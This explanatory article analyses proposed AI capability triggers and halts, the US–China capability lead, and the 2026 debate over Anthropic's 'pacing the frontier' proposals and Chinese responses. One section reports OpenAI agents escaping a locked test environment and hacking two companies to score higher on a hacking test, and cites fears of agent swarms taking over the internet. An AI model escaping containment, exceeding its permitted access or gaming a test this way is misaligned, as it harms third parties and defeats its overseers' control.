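# Early AI capability triggers and the charge that leaders use them to freeze rivals

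## What an early trigger is and whom it stops

An early capability trigger is a proposed rule that would require AI developers to stop building stronger models once their models reach an agreed level of ability, set close to what the best models can already do. Supporters propose such rules as a precaution against systems that people could not control or that could help criminals make weapons. Critics reply that a stop also freezes the ranking of competitors, which benefits whoever is ahead. The dispute is mostly about the United States and China, though the same suspicion arises between companies in one country.

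The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and their developers, at present mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A capability trigger is a level of ability that sets off an agreed consequence when a model crosses it. The most drastic consequence is a halt, in which developers stop work on more capable models, either for a fixed time or until they meet stated conditions. The leader is the party in front, and the follower (many writers say "laggard") is the party behind. The lead is the distance between them, measured in test scores or months. A trigger is early if it is set at, below or only slightly above what the leader can already do.

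One way to establish that a model has crossed the line is to test it. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, sets out "if-then commitments": if a model shows a "tripwire" ability, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, certain safeguards must be in place, and if necessary development waits until they are. The other way is to count the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Computing power is only a stand-in for ability, but the two tend to rise together and chips are easy to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes computing thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be risky. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out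 that better training methods get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Somebody has to keep lowering it for it to remain as strict.

Grandfathering lets a party keep what it had before a rule began, though others may no longer build it. Lock-in happens when a rule keeps the present ranking of competitors in place. Grandfathering can cause lock-in even if no one asks for special treatment, because a rule about training runs applies only to future training and doesn't cover finished models unless the drafters add a clause about them.

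### One line, several outcomes

Suppose the leader scores 100 on some index of capability and the follower scores 80. Each gains 5 points a month, and a treaty sets the trigger at 110.

Under a separate halt, each party stops only when its own models reach the line. The leader reaches it in month 2 and stops. The follower, at 90 by then, keeps advancing and catches up in month 6. The leader loses its whole lead, and a higher line would only have delayed this. The leader benefits only if it expected to fall behind, because the follower must also stop at the line and so can't overtake it.

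Under a common halt, everyone stops as soon as anyone crosses the threshold. Both parties stop in month 2, at 110 and 90, and the gap of 20 remains for as long as the halt lasts.

The same trigger can erase the leader's lead or preserve it, depending on whether it stops each company when that company reaches the line or stops everyone when the leader does. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies in the Carnegie primer are of the first kind, since each company promises to hold back its own models. A flat ceiling on training compute works the same way, because every follower may train up to it.

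Grandfathering gives a third result. If the treaty bars new training above 90 but exempts finished models, the leader keeps its 100 and the follower stops at 90. Without the exemption, the leader would have to shelve its best model, and both would end at 90. Whether a gap of 10 is a loss for a leader that started 20 ahead depends on what would have happened without the treaty. If the follower gained 6 points a month and the leader 5, the gap would shrink to 10 in ten months and close in twenty. A leader that cares about its lead after the tenth month therefore does better with the treaty.

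Speed matters under a common halt too. The gap that remains when everyone stops, in points, is:

| Monthly gain, leader and follower | Line at 110 | Line at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 and 6 | 18 | 0 |
| 7 and 5 | about 23 | about 49 |

With the faster follower, the leader reaches 110 in month 2, when the follower is at 92. Both reach 200 in month 20. If the line were at 260, the follower would cross it first, in month 30, and freeze the leader 10 points behind. When the leader is the faster one, the late line leaves it more than twice as far ahead as the early one.

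If the leader gains *a* points a month, the follower gains *b*, and the line is at *T*, the leader reaches the line after (*T* − 100)/*a* months. If the leader gets there first, the gap at the halt is 20 + (*a* − *b*)(*T* − 100)/*a*. Raising *T* widens the gap if *a* is larger than *b* and narrows it if *b* is larger.

A leader therefore has a selfish reason to want an early line only if it expects its lead to shrink and the rule either stops everyone at once or spares what the leader already has. A leader that is pulling away would prefer a late line or none. If the rule instead halts each developer separately, with no exemptions, no line preserves the lead.

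The size of the gap doesn't determine whether a model at 120 would be dangerous. If it would be, 110 is a sensible place to stop, whoever benefits. Ordinary caution is also a reason to set the line lower. The Carnegie primer explains that tests are usually easier than the real task of concern, so passing one shows only that a dangerous ability may be near. A commitment can therefore leave a "buffer" and take effect before the ability is clearly present. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A developer that gave no thought to its rivals could therefore propose the same line as one trying to freeze them.

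### How large the lead is now

A lead in months roughly predicts catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. In the example, a 20-point lead at 5 points a month is four months, and under the separate halt the follower took four months to catch up. The prediction holds only if the follower gains those points as fast as the leader did. The same conversion works for real indexes. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were an average of 8 points behind the best closed ones on its general capability index, or about four months.

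The newest figure for general ability is somewhat smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. (The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.) This lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

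Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This complicates setting a trigger, because only the leader knows how capable its best model is. A threshold that outsiders think is slightly above the frontier may be below what the leader's internal model can already do.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, reported that the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That result predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so it may already be slightly out of date. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months for the previous GLM model, depending on the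 type of test. The model performed like a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and like one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test data is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can train toward a test they can see, which would make open models look closer to the leaders on public benchmarks than they are.

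The gap between open and closed models differs somewhat from the gap between China and the United States. Amazon's Ergo is an open American model, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi. A closed Chinese model would not count as a follower. Direct comparisons of the two countries are rarer and tend to show a longer American lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Dan Wang, writing in November 2026 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months.

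Other accounts put the gap near zero. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index concluded in the spring that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March. In July, after Kimi K3's release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), although by Raschka's count Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out. Much of this disagreement is about units. The same index that yields a lag of three months gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 points, 92% of Fable 5.2's 368, which sounds like near parity. The choice of index also matters. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the model's October launch that it ranked second on a different Artificial Analysis score, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and above Fable 5.1.

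The ranking of American AI companies can change within weeks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. By November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had set a new record. A common halt would have locked in a tie in October but a single leader three weeks later.

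The gap between the two countries is much larger when measured in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which is probably among the largest AI data centers in China. They estimated its power supply from the cooling equipment on the roofs and its chips from Huawei's sales. They put its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

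National totals are also very unequal. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The gap is smaller when measured in electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data center capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. But a gigawatt supports less AI computing in China, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's.

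What a leader should expect from a halt depends partly on which of these measures it believes. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defends pacing, which means slowing capability gains without a full halt. It argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, which it puts at nine times China's, and that a few months' lead in research matters much less. It estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the leader in the index example gains points 1.9 times as fast as the follower, which still gains 5 a month, a common halt at 110 leaves a gap of about 25 points, and one at 200 leaves about 67. A leader that trusted this estimate would have no selfish reason to hurry the halt. Chip forecasts also support this view. *How far behind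 Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

The record so far does not show a leader pulling away at anything like that rate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka's figure for December, based on a different index, is three months. On hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. Followers have roughly kept pace despite having far fewer chips, and if that continues, raising or lowering a shared threshold would change little for the leader.

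Theft could change this calculation. Parrack concedes that China could erase much of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights, copying research secrets or distilling American models (training its own on their outputs). A leader that fears this has good reason to expect its lead to shrink, but a common halt would protect it poorly. The halt stops training but not theft, so a follower frozen at 90 would catch up the same day if it stole the leader's model.

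## Leading AI firms ask for limits, 2023 to 2026

### A pause at GPT-4's level

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, and no other public model matched it. The proposed limit was therefore the capability of the leading model, which is about as early as a trigger can be set.

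The proposed six-month pause would not have frozen OpenAI's rivals, because they could have kept training up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI waited. Google and Anthropic took roughly a year to match GPT-4, so the pause would have shortened OpenAI's lead without ending it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign the letter calling for the pause. He said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the pause might have delayed OpenAI less than it seemed.

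No laboratory paused in response to the letter. Elon Musk, a follower rather than a leader in AI, drew suspicion because he signed it about two weeks after registering a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada. xAI had no model yet, so a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would not have held it back and would have given it time to catch up. But Musk had also been warning about AI for nearly a decade, and other signers, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had no competing product.

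That May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for developing AI above a certain scale of capability. A few days later, OpenAI added that such rules should not apply to companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold.

Critics called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI startups, said that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. LeCun had a stake too, since Meta was giving away its model weights and a licensing system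 could have stopped Meta from doing so.

Unlike a halt, a license lets the leader keep developing AI, but it still favors the leader because challengers must pay to enter the market. OpenAI's exemption for small developers only partly addresses this advantage, because a developer loses the exemption once it grows strong enough to threaten the leaders.

Amodei did not support the 2023 pause either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that opened this autumn's debate, Amodei (2026) writes that the pause "made little sense back then" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Studying them for that purpose was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a trigger can come too early even for someone who takes the danger seriously, because researchers cannot yet make use of the extra time.

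### Employees ask for a brake

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic did not offer to pause first. In a statement quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, the company said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not bring about the wider deliberation that is missing.

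On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this to score higher on a hacking test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed about a week later. By the time of the Axios report, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies had signed it. IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the number above 1,300. The signers' central request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

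The signers asked for a way to slow AI development, not for a slowdown itself. Their letter is addressed to Washington and sets no capability level at which anyone would have to stop, so OpenAI could endorse it without changing anything it was doing. The signers also said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single laboratory from slowing down. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter is somewhat weaker evidence of a revolt from below.

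In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tried to fill in the missing mechanism. They define pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. They argue that pacing only the United States at first would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. If they are right, a leader that slows down loses less of its lead than it would if its rivals kept their pace.

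### Amodei's three steps

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were gambling with people's lives. Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet. The essay says similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

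The plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of that coordination is legally difficult, and Amodei says it will need government support. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

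Under the essay's proposal, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", the essay says. No capability test result would automatically trigger a halt.

The essay also asks Washington to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that it calls for a crackdown on "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries" and stronger security at AI companies as well. Anthropic had already urged tighter export controls in July and said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing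 the gap by distilling American models, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

| Request in the September essay | Who would have to act | Direct effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Frontier companies (Anthropic has committed) | None |
| Common standards and limits on speed | Companies in democracies, with government help | None |
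| Global coordination | The US and other governments, including China's | Slows them if China agrees |
| No sales of chips or chipmaking equipment; action on smuggling and remote access | The US government | Slows them without their consent |
| Action on distillation | The US government and AI companies | Slows them without their consent |
| Better security | AI companies | Leaves them less to steal |

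The two halves of the plan depend on each other. Shultz quotes the essay as saying that American companies can slow down, but that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. If they slow by more, Chinese projects pull ahead. In the earlier index example, the leader would use up its lead by stopping for four months, or by slowing from 5 points a month to 4 for 20 months.

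Yet Amodei also claims that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Both statements can be true only if the follower slows down too. If chip controls hold the follower to 4 points a month, the leader can drop to 4 and keep its 20-point gap indefinitely. If they hold it to 3, the leader can slow down and still pull away. Amodei expects something like the last case. According to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that quotes the passage, he believes the measures would slow China "enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

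That sentence is the best evidence for the charge that the plan locks in a ranking. But the safety argument also requires what it describes, if one accepts the argument's premises. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. The American lead is shorter than that, between three and nine months on most of the measures described earlier. China would therefore have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it was forced to. A 2026 Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 links the two aims in the same way. America is most likely to get China to cooperate on safety in the paper's scenario where America defends its advantage in computing power.

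Amodei writes that with a lead in AI, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this without showing how a better model turns into military power, which also takes factories, energy, minerals and trained people. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead might itself be dangerous, because Beijing could decide to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before it was too late.

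The other American leaders expressed support the same day. According to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right", and at 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Of the three, only Altman made a specific commitment. In his post, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

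### A speed limit and a six-week delay

Two months later, nobody had settled what pacing would involve. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* on November 18 that "no one knows what that means", so opponents attacked things that supporters didn't want and supporters promised benefits that might never arrive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave a partial answer on November 30. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined an American law with five elements.

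In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes much of the proposal's detail. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block releases, and even training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

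The most novel element is a required wait before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. The wait would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The company could continue research with its older models in the meantime.

Amodei also sees promise in "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if safety and security have not improved to match. Of the 2026 proposals, this capability trigger comes closest to the kind of rule that critics fear. But it would halt each developer separately, and an American law would not stop Chinese laboratories, so on its own such a rule tends to shrink the American lead. The export controls are the part of Amodei's program that could freeze rivals.

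A week after Part 2, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reported that Amodei was more open to a halt. He said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but questioned whether such an agreement would last.

Anthropic also chose to delay its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic calls this wait an experiment, and it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

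The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress, which simulates how AI speeds up AI research, to estimate how far each of these steps would push back later milestones. Lifland reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. That is about one day for every 17 that training is delayed. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better methods while the training run waits, and the run presumably benefits from those methods when it starts.

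The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. In the same model, it delays the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the legal wait are very uncertain, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

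A separate run of the model gives similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so any flaw in it would affect both. But under both estimates, Anthropic's current steps fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wrote about in September.

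### Commercial motives and real costs

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues from Anthropic's circumstances when it asked for limits. The company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf does not call Amodei a liar, but argues that moral concern and self-interest cannot be aligned in this way, so the industry should not be left to restrain itself. A companion note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), observes that Amodei was very concerned and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman said the same weekend that OpenAI would not go public this year, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

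The share offering is mixed evidence. Warnings that a product could take over the internet advertise its power. But a promise to develop it more slowly ought to worry buyers, and a company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to choose that moment to make one. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, notes that Anthropic's shares, which had briefly traded below their $83 offering price a week earlier, rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Part 2. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the estimate that the delay costs little.

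Investors in rival companies tend to make the harsher charge, that safety is a cover for shutting out competitors. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI startups, argued in 2023 that some executives wanted regulation to form a government-protected cartel. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for state laws that hurt startups. After the September essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote in a post that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to Global Times, which cites the BBC. Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat".

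The charge best fits the part of the program that deals with distillation. Cheap open models, many of them Chinese, compete directly with Anthropic's paid ones, and Shultz argues that this sort of copying is "a commercial concern" and not the national security threat that Amodei describes. It can be both, since whatever lets a rival undercut Anthropic's prices also spreads the abilities that Amodei fears. The charge doesn't fit the embedded evaluators well. They would burden a startup somewhat, but they mostly subject the company that hosts them to scrutiny. Karpf objects that they are too weak. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

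Part 2 also contains positions that a company seeking protection would have little reason to take. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from liability. Critics in Sacks's camp could answer that differing state laws are easier for a large company to handle than for a small one. That argument doesn't apply to liability, because the company with the most customers has the most to lose.

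The wait before internal use also falls on the leading company. Anthropic's wording covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company catching up would never have to wait. The training delay could hurt Anthropic's market position more than its capability. A six-week delay to its next model would equal nearly half of the 93-day lead that Raschka found Anthropic had over the best open model in early December, and OpenAI is even closer behind. These concessions are real but small. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, says the company sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

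The quick agreement of Musk, Altman and Hassabis is evidence against one version of the charge. If pacing mainly froze Anthropic's lead over other American companies, the heads of those companies had good reason to object. Their agreement isn't evidence against the wider version, in which the American leaders as a group hold back everyone behind them. Mok thought the messages looked almost coordinated and pointed to the competitive, financial and political stakes, but didn't question the writers' sincerity. The companies' employees provide better evidence of sincerity. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He is unlikely to have said this for the company's benefit shortly before it sells shares.

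Others object that the plan is far too weak. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei now offers to slow to 85. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. In this view, making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. These critics want stricter limits than the ones Amodei's accusers call a ploy, and most of them have no frontier model to protect.

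Leavy (2026) makes the opposite criticism in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise said in September that the country would lose its edge to China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The plan could entrench the American lead or give it away, depending on which half the government adopts. Limits on American companies without controls on China would help China. Controls alone would help the United States but would not slow the companies that Amodei says are moving too fast.

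The second outcome looks likelier for now. Export controls need only a decision in Washington, and Mowshowitz lists three existing chip bills that Part 2 supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei concedes that limits on the speed of American companies raise legal problems, and Part 2 offers only "an early outline" of the law that would impose them. Even if the author is sincere, the export controls, which are the self-serving half of the program, could be the only part enacted.

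## How China has read the American proposals

Chinese commentators noticed the same imbalance in Anthropic's program, and many concluded that the talk of safety is a cover for keeping China behind. The government's statements were more guarded, so it helps to distinguish what officials, state newspapers and scientists said.

### Officials, state newspapers and scientists

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, gave the Chinese government's direct answer to Amodei's September essay two days after it appeared. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) quotes Guo as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. He was answering a reporter's question about Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. In the reported reply, he neither said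 whether AI development should slow down nor accused Anthropic of trying to freeze China's position.

The commerce ministry used harsher language, but apparently about distillation. Stan presents its charge of "technological hegemony" as a reply to Amodei, but the phrase matches a ministry statement of September 9, three days before the essay. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) translates the statement in full. The ministry was answering three American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. It replied that American companies distill too, including from Chinese open models, and that Washington calls the practice an attack only when Chinese companies do it. The ministry had also responded in July to American accusations about how Moonshot built Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of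 Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation from a Georgetown University research center, it argued that distillation is widespread in both countries but denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all.

The most senior official to make something like the lock-in charge was Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service. On September 13 he published an essay on AI risks in the journal of the country's internet regulator. According to *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, he warned that countries with an advantage in AI may cite national security to impose controls on technology, "monopolize" industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems. The essay was long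 and came out one day after Amodei's, so it was probably not written as a reply. If it wasn't, the suspicion was already established in Beijing before Amodei called for a slowdown.

State newspapers had made the accusation even earlier. In May, Tang and Hu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, an article in the official Science and Technology Daily, that Anthropic hoped in a policy paper to "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Within a week of the September essay, the nationalist Global Times ran several reports quoting Chinese researchers and industry analysts.

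In the best-known criticism, Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, calls the proposal a move by front-runners to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers", which would make them "rule-setters" instead of racers (Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). Liu Dian of Fudan University makes the usual regulatory-capture argument that established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits more easily than later entrants. Xin Qiang, also at Fudan, says more mildly that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026).

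Liu's argument applies better to competition between American companies than between countries. An American audit requirement would not burden a laboratory in Hangzhou unless the laboratory sold in the United States or Beijing adopted the same rule. The requirement would hold China back only as part of a global system, which Amodei hopes will eventually exist.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, comes closest to describing when a leader gains from an early trigger. Qi quotes him as saying that companies which are ahead, and finding it harder to stay ahead, want everyone else to slow down. He also predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is weak evidence against that prediction. The Global Times similarly cited Anthropic's continued purchases of computing power, including $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and about $1.25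 billion a month from SpaceX. These contracts show that the company expected to keep growing, but it might still accept a limit that also bound its rivals.

A commercial motive is easier to support. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Chinese open-source models challenge Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wants to protect the company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for civilization turns an ordinary company into "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and the barriers to entry. But Liu also said the long-term risks should be taken seriously. The newspaper chooses whom to quote, so agreement among its interviewees is limited evidence of what Chinese experts think in general.

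On December 2, two days after Amodei's second essay, several senior Chinese advisers at a conference in Hong Kong discussed the American calls to slow frontier AI research. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a South China Morning Post report on their remarks. Gao Wen, who heads Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount." Gong Ke, who directs a government-linked institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not a few chief executives. He would regulate AI like civil aviation, imposing strict safety requirements without slowing new designs.

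Gao would, however, allow restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives without human direction. This amounts to a capability trigger, and it covers much of what worries Amodei. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance and moderated the panel, added that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. His point supports setting the trigger well short of the danger, as the Carnegie primer's "buffer" does.

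### Held back whether or not it agrees

Chinese critics most often object that Amodei's essay asks for both China's cooperation and restrictions on China. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei admits global pacing needs China's cooperation, yet wants limits on chips, computing power and models that would widen the American lead.

The critics argue that Washington can restrict chips without China's consent, so the restrictions will come whatever Beijing says about pacing. They see no offer to lift them in return for Chinese restraint. Amodei also says that the United States should slow down only as far as its lead allows, so it would speed up again before China caught up. The critics conclude that China should expect to remain behind whether or not it agrees to pacing.

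The earlier index makes this concrete. The leader starts 20 points ahead and slows from 5 points a month to 4. Chip controls hold the follower to 3 points a month; without them it would gain 5. China can accept or refuse a speed limit of 4 points a month that would apply to both countries. After ten months the gap, in points, is:

| | Controls stay | Washington lifts controls |
|---|---|---|
| China refuses the limit | 30 | 10 |
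| China accepts the limit | 30 | 20 |

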